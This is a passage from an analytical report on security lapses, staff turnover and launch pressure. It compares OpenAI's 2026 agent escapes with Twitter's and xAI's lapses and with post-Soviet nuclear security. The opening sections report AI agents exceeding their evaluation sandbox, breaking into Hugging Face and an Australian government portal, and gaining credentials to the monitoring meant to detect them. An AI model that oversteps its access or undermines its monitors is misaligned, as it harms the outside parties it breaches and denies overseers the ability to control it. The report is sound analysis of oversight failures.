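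| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |
| 20 September | Monitoring flagged an agent that had reached an outside chatbot | The automatic stop failed, and stopping the run by hand took over two hours |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that staff had failed to notice the agents' behaviour for weeks, but OpenAI's later investigation found that one team had noticed in May. In June, on-call staff answered the alarm and traced its cause. The failures were in the routines for passing on what people had seen and for deciding when to stop.

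OpenAI also had not extended its software for checking models' written reasoning to the evaluations involved, although the software already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it had improved that version using what the investigation found.

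Without that monitoring, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI took longer to discover an earlier case, in which an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. It discovered this on 11 August while reviewing past activity, and told the government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian authorities said the agent had not reached individuals' personal data.

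The September failure is the most informative about discipline because OpenAI had just rewritten its procedures. In August it said that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours. The published accounts do not establish whether the alert was in the most severe category. Mediafax reports that monitoring had rated the severity of some similar cases too low. Some assessments had also assumed that an agent had failed to get out because it had not found the information it was looking for.

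An automatic stop is meant to reduce the work people must do during an emergency. If staff expect the software to act and it does not, they may lose time before they take over. A rehearsal could have exposed the problem if it had tested the whole sequence, from the alert to the run stopping. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, revised its response procedures and added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same escape.

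### Whether anyone has blamed staffing

In its August account, OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to the models' behaviour, safeguards that did not cover internal evaluations, and weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings. It does not mention a staff shortage. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the period from 7 to 13 July but concentrated on what the agents did and why. Nobody with access to the company's records has publicly tied the failures to departures or unfilled posts.

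Staffing may still have been a factor. After the incident, OpenAI moved employees from other work to security, safety and alignment, which set back its research significantly. It evidently had people it could move, so any earlier shortage in those areas came at least partly from its priorities.

The order of events also weakens the case that the July reorganisation caused the lapses. The first three warnings in the table came before Heidecke's reported departure on 11 July and the change to the Preparedness team at the end of the month. Rumours of a reorganisation may have distracted staff, and earlier departures may have removed people who would have recognised the danger, but there is no public evidence for either. The reorganisation came before the slow response on 20 September and could have contributed to it, but so could the new procedures, which staff had had only weeks to learn.

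### Three dismissals and an old mailbox

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI objected to how they communicated with outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Balesni denies sharing company secrets, and all three consider the stated reasons a pretext.

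OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside groups. It has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge the dispute.

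If OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals enforced its security rules. If the researchers are correct, the company has weakened oversight and made employees less willing to report problems or talk to outside investigators. Either way, OpenAI lost two people who knew how an important set of controls had failed.

Wang's account of her dismissal from OpenAI bears on the access reviews described earlier. She said the company dismissed her over access to an executive's email. According to her, she had once needed the mailbox for work, but when she no longer did, she could not get the IT department to remove her access. OpenAI has not publicly answered this claim. If it is true, a routine process failed even though the employee herself had asked for less access. The fix would have taken a few minutes, but a single case is not enough to establish whether the IT department was short of staff.

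### Robinson's argument for redundancy

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same week, after three and a half years. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too risky to release. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

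Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and strengthening the safeguards. This is a reasonable way to learn when mistakes are small and reversible. But it makes occasional failures inevitable, and Robinson argued that these become more dangerous as models grow more capable. If people could permanently lose control of a future system, the developer might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

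The proposed alternative is to run AI companies more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes Robinson describing their "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which are meant to prevent one person's error from causing a disaster. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred emergencies will both fail about once in ten thousand if their failures are independent, but the second adds almost no protection if the same fault disables both.

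Layers of defense are hard to keep independent against AI agents, because the agents can look for a way past each layer and share what they find. Axios reported that in July, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's own security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it. Extra layers can also make drift harder to notice, as Rasmussen warned. Even so, the two independent blocks OpenAI added in September follow the principle Robinson recommends.

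Redundancy takes staff time to design and test, and Robinson says staff did not have that time. The Israeli business daily Globes reports Robinson as saying that colleagues were so busy with successive launches that they hardly had time to consider larger changes, let alone make them. Staff were short of time even though the company could afford to hire. Robinson also could not recall a colleague who had worked professionally on keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or preventing financial systems from collapsing, and wants AI companies to draw on such people.

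Robinson experienced launch pressure directly because the safety reports had to accompany each major release, but the job gave less direct knowledge of the security team's workload. The essay was also part of a public campaign, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was Robinson's own, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

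OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It said it was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. Recent evidence supports its claim that it holds models back. On 28 September, after the reorganisation, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in alignment tests.

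Both training pauses, however, came after agents had escaped, which fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems once they appear. OpenAI also did not address the complaint about time in its reply, since a company can hold back a dangerous model and still give its staff too little time to repair the process that produced it.

### Anthropic as a comparison

Anthropic has had a similar mix of lapses and departures without an obvious shortage of money. ETV Bharat reported that its annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Robinson pointed out in the essay summarised by Globes that Anthropic had also acknowledged that a configuration mistake had disabled some of its safeguards.

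A wrong setting can turn off a safeguard that a company has paid for, installed and tested, and fast-growing companies change their settings often. To prevent this, someone has to check each change, or software has to confirm regularly that the safeguard is still running. A small team can do both if it makes time, while a large team can fail if each person assumes someone else has checked.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Sharma wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about the pace of AI development. Nobody has publicly linked either resignation to the configuration mistake.

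Coxon's case suggests that lapses can also cause departures. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face incident, a failure at OpenAI, contributed to Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic. Robinson also cited OpenAI's incidents among the reasons for leaving. Counting resignations and incidents in the same year would make turnover look like a cause of lapses even if people were mostly leaving because of the lapses.

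### Turnover, speed, growth or harder models

Turnover could plausibly weaken security, because people take undocumented knowledge with them and their replacements need time to learn which alarms matter. But high-profile resignations are a poor measure of how much knowledge a company has lost, since newspapers report a safety leader's exit but not the hiring of ten security engineers. Resignations also increase as a company grows, even if its turnover rate stays the same. With 10% annual turnover, a company loses 10 people a year when it has 100 employees and 50 when it has 500.

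Growth also creates some of the same problems as turnover. Half of a security team is new if it grows from 40 to 80 people without losing anyone, or if it stays at 40 but replaces 20. The growing team keeps all 40 experienced members, but they have to train 40 new ones, probably while protecting more systems. An outsider who sees that half of the on-call staff are new cannot tell which happened. The remedies differ, because a retention bonus may help keep experienced staff on a team that is losing them but does not slow hiring on a growing team.

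Robinson's explanation is speed. This fits the lack of time for larger changes and perhaps the decision to let an evaluation continue in June, although OpenAI has not said that a deadline influenced that decision. Hiring more people may not help if managers use them to launch more models.

Models are also getting harder to contain. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In other words, the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended. A fully staffed team using last year's precautions might have failed too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also reported breaches by their models, which suggests a shared cause. The cause could be more capable models, but all four companies were also growing and competing with one another.

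The difficult model made the lapse dangerous, but applying existing safeguards could have greatly reduced the danger. In a version of the evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It is unclear why nobody had applied these safeguards. Possible reasons include a shortage of staff, haste, or a belief that internal tests did not need them.

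A company's internal records could help separate these explanations. Investigators could compare how quickly staff answered alarms whose owners had left and alarms whose owners had stayed, in the same month and on similar systems. If staff were slower to answer alarms whose owners had left, turnover would be a better explanation than speed, growth or the models, which would have affected both groups. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published these records.

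## Staff losses at Twitter and xAI

Two former executives of Twitter, the social network now called X, estimated under oath how many of its controls lost their owners when staff left. Outsiders cannot tell how many did at OpenAI or Anthropic. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut about half its staff eight days later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could question people about what happened next because Twitter was already under a government order on data security. xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, bought X in 2025 and has since lost most of its own co-founders. Much of the evidence about xAI's safety work comes from anonymous former staff.

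### Twitter before the sale

In 2011 the FTC accused Twitter of misleading users about how well it protected their private information, after intruders got into its systems. Twitter settled by agreeing to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it. In May 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had broken that agreement between 2013 and 2019 by using phone numbers and email addresses collected for account security to target advertisements. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order lasting 20 years. The order required it to assess the risks of every new or changed product before launch, control access to databases of personal information and test its safeguards at least once a year.

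Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who was Twitter's head of security until January 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half the employees could reach live systems and user data, and that more than half of the company's roughly 500,000 servers ran outdated or unsupported software. The complaint became public in August 2022, and Zatko testified under oath to a Senate committee that September. Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and called the complaint inaccurate.

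If Zatko was right, Twitter already had poor security when Musk bought it, and some of the problems after the sale predated it. It is easier to establish when the staff responsible for specific security controls left.

### How many controls lost their owners

Twitter began layoffs on 4 November 2022. The chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned on 9 November, and the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, the next day. In mid-November, Musk told the remaining staff to confirm in writing that they wanted to work for a "hardcore" Twitter, and treated anyone who did not reply as having left. By April 2023, about 80% of the workforce had reportedly gone.

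The best public account of how the staff losses affected security is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), a court filing that cites testimony from four former employees and an outside auditor. Kissner testified that about half the controls in the information security programme no longer had an owner. Kieran put the share of privacy controls without an owner at about 37%. Nearly half of the team responsible for security governance, risk and compliance had left.

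Kissner and Kieran both resigned within a week of the layoffs, so their estimates mainly describe the first few days. David Roque, a partner at Ernst & Young (EY), which Twitter had hired to carry out the outside assessment, gave testimony covering a longer period. He said information from the company still showed gaps in the ownership of controls in December and January. EY's main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months.

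A security control does not necessarily fail when its owner leaves. Software that blocks outside access to a database can keep working for months, whereas an access review stops if nobody does it. The published testimony does not separate these two kinds of control, so the fact that half the controls lost their owners does not mean that half of Twitter's security stopped working. But nobody was responsible for noticing if one of those controls failed, so a count of ownerless controls can be a useful warning sign.

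Kissner testified that some protections had been "effectively dismantled", including reviews of product launches and controls on access to data. Kissner also testified that layoffs and pressure to cut costs had hindered work on technical limits to how Twitter used contact details, the problem that had led to the 2022 order.

### Who approved changes

Kissner, Fogarty and Kieran had been the last three members of the Data Governance Committee, which decided how Twitter should change its data practices to comply with the order. Musk, who was also chief executive and sole director, took over supervision of the privacy and security programme. He told staff that Twitter would do whatever it took to follow the letter and spirit of the order, according to The Wall Street Journal's *FTC Twitter Investigation Sought Elon Musk's Internal Communications*.

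At a meeting around 10 November, Seth Wilson, who ran threat management, asked where to report security incidents now that both chiefs had left. Wilson testified that Musk said he was "the single person responsible" and told Wilson to come straight to him. This made it clear where to report a serious incident, but Musk, who also ran Tesla and SpaceX, could not perform or supervise all the routine checks that the departed staff had handled.

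Musk also made some of the requests that these checks were meant to question. Wilson described a screenshot of a text message in which Musk ordered that an executive assistant get immediate access to certain systems, and that anyone who stood in the way be fired. Wilson thought the access did not fit the assistant's job. In December Musk ordered staff to move servers between data centres within days or weeks. Company policy was to wipe servers before they left a building, but Wilson said there was no time to devise a process that complied, and the servers were moved with data still on them.

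In a third case the safeguards worked. Musk reportedly wanted an outside journalist to have unlimited access to Twitter's systems, and the company assigned the journalist a laptop and an internal account. Longtime security employees intervened, and the journalist ended up working through Twitter staff instead of having direct access. This outcome depended on those employees having kept their jobs through the cuts and being willing to object. The FTC (2024) later wrote to Congress about the episode.

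### One review, from owner to auditor

Twitter's mandatory pre-launch product review shows how a control can lapse. Under the 2022 order, staff had to assess whether a new feature put users' information at risk. If the risk was material, they had to write a report on what data the feature would collect, who could see that data and which safeguards were needed, and record whether they approved the feature. Security and privacy staff did this work, and Kieran was the senior executive for privacy.

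In early November Musk wanted to launch a new version of Twitter Blue, a subscription that let people buy a verification badge. Kissner testified that Musk insisted on launching immediately, although teams had shrunk so much that they were struggling to keep Twitter running. According to Kieran, the security and privacy review did not follow the company's usual process because the product team was moving so fast. Andrew Sayler, the director of security engineering, said the company had not acted on some of the security team's recommendations, including ways to reduce the risk that people would buy badges to impersonate others. People did buy badges for that purpose, and Twitter suspended the service within days.

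Haste and short staffing had already weakened the review when the service launched on 9 November. Kieran, the executive who could have restored it, did not resign until after the launch, so this lapse cannot be attributed to a vacancy.

The order contained several checks that might have exposed the gap, but most were slow or relied on the company:

| Check required by the order | Why it could miss a lapsed review |
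| --- | --- |
| Quarterly report to the board | Musk was the only director and also supervised the programme |
| Yearly test of the safeguards | Twitter's own staff were responsible for it, and many had left |
| Yearly attempt to break into the network | This finds technical weaknesses, not reviews that nobody has done |
| Outside assessment | The first was not due until 25 July 2023 |

If a review lapsed on 10 November 2022, an outside assessor might therefore not have seen the lapse for about eight and a half months. Later assessments cover two years and are due 60 days after the period ends, so if a review lapsed just after a period began, the next report could be about 26 months away. The company has to send these later reports to the FTC only on request.

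The outside assessment also depended on Twitter having enough staff to help with it. EY had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but Twitter said in December that it did not have the resources. In February Twitter proposed starting on 15 March. EY resigned on 27 February because it doubted that there was enough time left and that any executive could vouch for the programme. Twitter then had to find a replacement with five months left.

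In practice, the Twitter Blue lapse was discovered much sooner, because millions of people could see the fake accounts and the FTC was already asking questions. A skipped review of who can copy a database or model weights would cause no such public embarrassment.

### The company's reply and the order today

In 2023 X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked a federal court to end or change its settlement with the FTC, arguing that the agency was harassing it. The FTC had sent three demand letters in the five months before the sale and 17 after it, the latter containing more than 200 demands. Roque had testified that the FTC seemed to be trying to influence EY's findings before EY had begun its work. The government replied that mass layoffs and the loss of the executives in charge were good reasons to ask questions, and that Roque had not blamed the FTC for EY's resignation.

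In November 2023, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request (*Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order*, 2023) because the obligations came from the FTC's own order, which the court had no power to change. The judge did not decide whether Twitter's controls had lapsed or whether the FTC had gone too far.

X Corp. gave a better answer three years later, in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). FTI Consulting, which replaced EY with the FTC's approval, had found from interviews, documents and tests of controls that the company maintained the required programme from May 2023 to May 2025, with no material noncompliance. The company also says that it has never violated the order, that everyone responsible for the original failures has left, and that compliance has cost it nearly $17 million since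 2022.

FTI's finding is good evidence that a much smaller company can run a security programme that satisfies an outside assessor. It is weak evidence about security during the winter of the layoffs, because the period FTI assessed began more than six months after they started. FTI had also assessed the preceding year, which included the layoffs, but the findings X Corp. quotes come from the later assessment.

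X Corp. wants the FTC to cancel the order or end it by 31 December 2026, before the company has to start preparing for another assessment. The FTC (2026) took public comments until 2 July. Twelve states led by Iowa supported the company and privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Three senators also objected, pointing out that the order covers Twitter's successors and that compliance costs about $4.25 million a year for a company Musk had valued at $44 billion (Senator Markey's office, *Letter to FTC on X Petition*, 2026). The FTC had not announced a decision by early December, so the order still applied.

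If the FTC grants the petition, X will lose its regular outside assessment. The company says its programmes would continue, partly because European and Californian privacy laws require similar work. That may be true, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

### Departures and lapses at xAI

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders. Six had left by mid-February 2026, two of them in the same week, and after further departures only a minority of the original group remained. Musk attributed some of the February exits to a reorganisation. Prominent departures like these, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, are weak evidence about security routines.

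Departures from xAI's safety team are more relevant to this question. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of the already small team, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures in the preceding weeks. At the time xAI was facing criticism because its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexualised images of women and children without consent. In February The Verge quoted an unnamed former employee who called safety a "dead" organisation at xAI. A former employee may know the company well and may also resent it, and readers cannot judge either without knowing who the source is. The comment was also mainly about the text and images Grok would produce, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone was protecting the model weights.

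xAI has also laid people off, including about 500 data annotators in September 2025 and more staff in November 2026. The size of a layoff does not reveal whether any of those who left owned a security control.

The evidence of specific lapses is firmer, although none of it is sworn testimony. The table is based on reports by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, a report in Forbes and xAI's own public explanations.

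| Date in 2025 | Lapse | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March to 30 April | A key to private and unreleased models, which an employee had posted publicly, kept working after a warning | KrebsOnSecurity |
| 14 May | Someone changed Grok's standing instructions without permission, bypassing the review of such changes | xAI |
| 7–8 July | A faulty update led Grok to echo extremist posts for 16 hours | xAI |
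| 13 July | A US government employee posted another key, which gave access to about 50 models | KrebsOnSecurity |
| August | Search engines were showing hundreds of thousands of conversations that users had shared by link | Forbes |

The first case is the most informative about routines. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked keys, warned the xAI employee on 2 March. The key still worked 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. Anthropic, as described earlier, disabled a leaked key within 90 minutes of learning about it in 2026. At xAI, the warning had gone to the employee who leaked the key, and evidently nobody else checked that it was disabled. Neither of the leaked keys would have let a stranger copy the weights.

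In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files to a personal device in July before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If the allegation is true, xAI's controls did not prevent the copying, but the company discovered it within weeks.

Most of these lapses happened before most of the co-founders left and while xAI was raising billions of dollars. They look more like effects of fast growth than of losing staff or funding.

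### Musk's case against separate safety departments

After the reports in February 2026, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and that a separate safety department can be powerless and exist to reassure outsiders. This argument has some merit, because the engineer who builds a feature is often best placed to make it safe, and may take less care if another team is supposed to catch mistakes. Before Musk bought Twitter, it had security and privacy departments and was under an order requiring a security programme, yet it misused contact details for years. If Zatko's complaint was accurate, those departments had also failed to fix some basic problems.

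The cuts at Twitter were close to a test of what happens when security and compliance departments shrink suddenly. Nobody took over much of their work, according to two executives under oath and an auditor who saw the gaps persist. In November 2022 The Verge reported that a Twitter lawyer had warned in an internal message that engineers would have to certify their own compliance with the FTC's rules. An engineer who has just lost half their colleagues and has a launch this week is unlikely to take on a departed colleague's access review unless asked.

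Making safety everyone's job also requires that people can refuse an unsafe request, which is hard if the request comes with a threat of dismissal. The employees who limited the journalist's access managed to refuse, but they were security specialists with long experience of the company, the kind of people a separate department employs.

This testimony about Twitter is considerably stronger evidence than the anonymous comments about xAI. The witnesses testified under oath and by name, and they described events that the company could contradict from its own records. X Corp. mostly disputed the FTC's motives and conduct. The testimony is limited, however, because the witnesses had left the company and government lawyers chose which passages to quote.

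A product engineer can own a control without a separate department if the company names that person, gives them time for it and appoints a successor when they leave. Some checks do need independence, since the person who asks for access should not also approve it. xAI seems to have accepted part of this in its draft risk framework of February 2025, which said it intended to name a risk owner for each main area, including cyberattacks and loss of control. It is not publicly known whether xAI has kept those posts filled as people left.

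## Russian nuclear sites after the Soviet collapse

Russian nuclear sites kept many of their workers and guards in the 1990s, unlike Twitter, which lost many of the people responsible for its controls within days. But the state stopped paying staff on time, and some sites could no longer pay for heat or electricity. The sites held an estimated 603 metric tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium is enough for a bomb. One or two people could carry that much, and the material was fairly safe to handle.

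### How Soviet sites protected their material

The Soviet Union made much of its bomb material in closed cities. Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996), an American television documentary, describes places that appeared on no map, including one 800 feet beneath a mountain and reachable only by special train. Guards kept outsiders away, the state kept workers under surveillance, and the penalties for breaking security rules were severe.

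The workers also had good jobs to lose. In a 1996 Frontline interview mistakenly titled *Yuri Smirnov*, the engineer Leonid Smirnov described the Luch research plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, as an elite workplace. He said that it paid well, that several generations of the same family worked there, and that staff did not tell their neighbours where they worked.

Sites measured the nuclear material itself less carefully. Luch weighed its uranium but accepted about 3% as "irretrievable loss" during processing. It had no radiation detectors at its exits. GAO found that Russian sites generally lacked modern equipment to detect a theft quickly.

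Soviet nuclear sites relied largely on workers' loyalty and fear of punishment to prevent theft. This could work while the state was strong, because a worker who stole uranium risked going to prison and losing a good job, and had little chance of meeting a foreign buyer. After 1991, wages fell behind and organised crime grew. As loyalty and fear weakened, the sites had little measuring equipment to fall back on.

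### Unpaid guards and disconnected alarms

Prices in Russia rose much faster than wages in 1992, and in August 1998 the government defaulted on its debts and the rouble collapsed. *Loose nukes fears* (Bunn 1998) collects reports of events at nuclear sites that autumn. Some 47,000 unpaid nuclear workers joined protests, and their union put the back wages at over $400 million. The atomic energy minister told protesting workers that the government owed the ministry more than $170 million and had paid it nothing for two months.

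In Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed city in Siberia with a large stock of plutonium, wages were three months late. The heating was off for weeks because a lack of money delayed fuel for the reactor that warmed the city.

At some sites, guards left their posts to look for food. Others were reluctant to patrol because they had no winter uniforms, and some who had not been paid for months were expected to stand in unheated posts in sub-freezing weather. American visitors to the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow saw a building that held 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium but had no guard, because the institute could not afford the salary of $200 a month.

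Equipment did not make up for the missing guards. Power companies cut off some sites over unpaid bills, which shut down the alarms, cameras and radiation monitors. Elsewhere, guards tired of false warnings switched off alarms or cut their cables. A site with money could have repaired the alarms, though even a well-paid guard might disable one that kept giving false warnings.

Even the troops who protected finished nuclear weapons had no priority for pay. Their commander said in October that they had been paid only up to July, and that the army was helping officers get potatoes and vegetables for the winter.

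Bunn was collecting alarming stories, so his list does not show how many sites had no such problems. The minister also had a reason to make the debt sound bad. But the reports came from many places, and GAO's auditors later named late wages among the reasons the risk of theft had increased.

### The theft at Luch, 1992

Smirnov had been a loyal employee of Luch for more than 25 years, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. He weighed highly enriched uranium, kept the accounts and gave the uranium out to research teams. In 1992 he was still paid, but prices were rising so fast that his salary no longer covered clothes or furniture. Then he read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium.

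From May to September, when his colleagues went out to smoke, he poured uranium enriched to 90% into a small vial, about 60 grams at a time. He wiped the vial, wrapped it in paper, took it home in his bag and emptied it into a jar on the balcony. Investigators later put the total at 1,538 grams, or about 26 vials, about 6% of the amount GAO considered enough for a bomb.

The main control that failed was the plant's uranium accounting, which allowed for losses of 3%. Smirnov worked neatly and lost less than that, so he could take about 1% a month without exceeding the limit. He both weighed the material and recorded the weight, so no one else was in a position to notice. Frontline reports that the missing uranium left no trace in the plant's books.

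Smirnov stopped taking uranium when he thought he had enough. On 9 October he left for Moscow to find a buyer, carrying the uranium in three metal containers wrapped in lead. He hoped to make about $500, two years' salary, and replace a 40-year-old refrigerator and an old gas stove. At Podolsk station he greeted some neighbours, and police arrested the whole group because they suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from a factory. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different account, in which police suspected Smirnov of stealing equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either account. A court gave him three years' probation.

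Smirnov said he would never have stolen without the economic chaos, which is plausible given what he wanted to buy. The loss allowance and the unguarded exits were almost certainly older than the chaos, but the fall in the value of his pay gave him a motive to exploit them.

### The naval thefts near Murmansk, 1993

On the night of 29 July 1993, thieves took two fuel rods, each eight feet long, from storage at Andreeva Guba, a naval base on the Kola Peninsula near Murmansk. They cut an alarm wire that ran exposed along the ground and forced a padlock with a metal bar. They carried the rods to a deserted building, cut off the section containing 1.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 36%, and hid it in the woods outside the base.

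Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* describes a military prosecutor's investigation of the theft. According to the prosecutor, the thieves needed help only from the guard on duty at the alarm post. That guard, a sailor named Antonov, was an obvious suspect and eventually confessed, as did another sailor, Popov. They received sentences of four and five years. Both said that two officers had helped them, but the court acquitted the officers for lack of proof.

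*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), a review of smuggling cases from the former Soviet Union, reports that security forces discovered the theft of the rods the same day. Guards can count fuel rods, but the uranium at Luch was loose material that lost a little weight during processing, so counting containers would not have exposed the theft there.

That November a naval officer took 4.5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 20%, from the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk. The officer's brother, who worked there, had said it was poorly guarded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*. The uranium stayed in a garage for about seven months. The authorities found out when a suspect's brother asked a co-worker for help finding a buyer and the co-worker told them.

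### The American repair programme

The United States began helping Russia secure its nuclear sites in the early 1990s, and the US Department of Energy set up the main programme for protecting bomb material in 1995. Teams from American laboratories designed the security improvements with Russian staff.

The teams started with quick fixes. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put seals on containers. Sites also began requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. The teams then added fences, motion detectors, cameras and central alarm stations. At Mayak, a major plutonium producer, they laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium.

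The full systems included better accounting, with bar codes and tamper-resistant seals on containers so that staff could check the stock quickly. The department also paid for a national database of nuclear material, but by early 2001 only 20% of the sites with bomb material were reporting to it.

Another part of the programme moved material to fewer places, on the same reasoning that favours keeping fewer copies of model weights. The navy moved tens of tons of reactor fuel from poorly protected stores to two new complexes. The United States also paid two Russian sites to take highly enriched uranium from elsewhere and dilute it until it was unusable in bombs. The sites had diluted about 17 tons when the project ended.

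*Nuclear security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2018) reports that the Americans learned of only one site that had given up all its highly enriched uranium under this project. Operators of research reactors feared that they would lose status and funding if they gave up the uranium. Doing so often saved little money on security, because the rules still required protection against sabotage. Russia destroyed far more, 500 tons, under a separate sale agreement completed in 2013, but it is unclear whether that cleared many buildings of the material.

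Other programmes paid people. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, funded by the United States, the European Union and Japan, gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research to make them less likely to sell their knowledge abroad. The grants did little for guards, some of whom lacked winter coats.

The Americans tried to make the improvements last after their funding ended. They supported two training centres and a two-year graduate course, helped sites write operating procedures, and paid for spare parts and warranties. They also began choosing Russian-made equipment, which sites could repair more easily. The department had planned to support each site for up to three years after installation but found that some would need longer.

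GAO's figures give the position in February 2001. The tonnage in the last row is what remains of the total.

| Stage of work | Buildings | Material, metric tons | Share of material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 81 | 86 | 14% |
| Quick fixes only | 34 | 106 | 18% |
| Work under way | 68 | 130 | 22% |
| No work started | 69 | about 281 | 47% |

The department had spent $557.9 million by the end of fiscal year 2000. In 1995 it had expected to finish installing the systems by 2002 for $400 million, but by 2001 it estimated that the whole programme would cost $2.2 billion and continue until 2020. That estimate included $823 million to finish the installations and nearly as much, $712 million, to help Russia run and support them.

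American teams could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings, most of them at weapons laboratories, so more money alone would not have solved the problem. The programme later expanded to cover about 210 buildings and 97 storage areas for nuclear weapons, a large share of both, according to Bunn and Kovchegin. Some of the progress figures were generous. GAO noted in 2007 that the department counted buildings as secure after limited upgrades, even when it planned more work on them.

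### Open gates and empty containers

For the 2001 report, GAO's auditors visited nine sites that had new equipment and found problems at three. One left the gate to its central store open and unattended during the day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards ignored the metal detectors when visitors set them off, and the radiation monitors did not work. Its alarm cables were also exposed, a weakness that the thieves at Andreeva Guba had used. The third site had received heavy containers that it could bolt to the floor, but some were empty while material remained in older, weaker ones.

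Nine sites are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and Russia had agreed to let the auditors see them. A team of American specialists that reviewed 30 sites was more positive, finding that the systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22. But it worked mostly from documents and meetings with the people who had installed the equipment.

Nobody was systematically checking whether the systems kept working. An American laboratory had designed a way to measure this from 30 elements, including alarm tests and guard performance, but the department rejected it as too complex and time-consuming.

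Lack of money explains some of the security problems, but not the open gate, which would have cost nothing to close. In 1998 Bunn reported that new equipment sat unused because sites could not pay to maintain it. Officials at six of the nine sites GAO visited said they would find it hard to run the systems without help.

Another reason, Bunn and Kovchegin suggest, is that the two countries meant different things by "sustainability". Russian staff generally understood it as keeping equipment in repair and stocking spare parts, so a gate with working locks would meet their definition even if it stood open all day. The Americans meant maintaining a high level of security, which also requires people to use the equipment properly and test it, but they did not do enough to establish a shared definition.

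Luch went from having weak security to being a model for other sites. Bunn and Kovchegin credit this change largely to managers who made security a priority.

### After most cooperation ended in 2014

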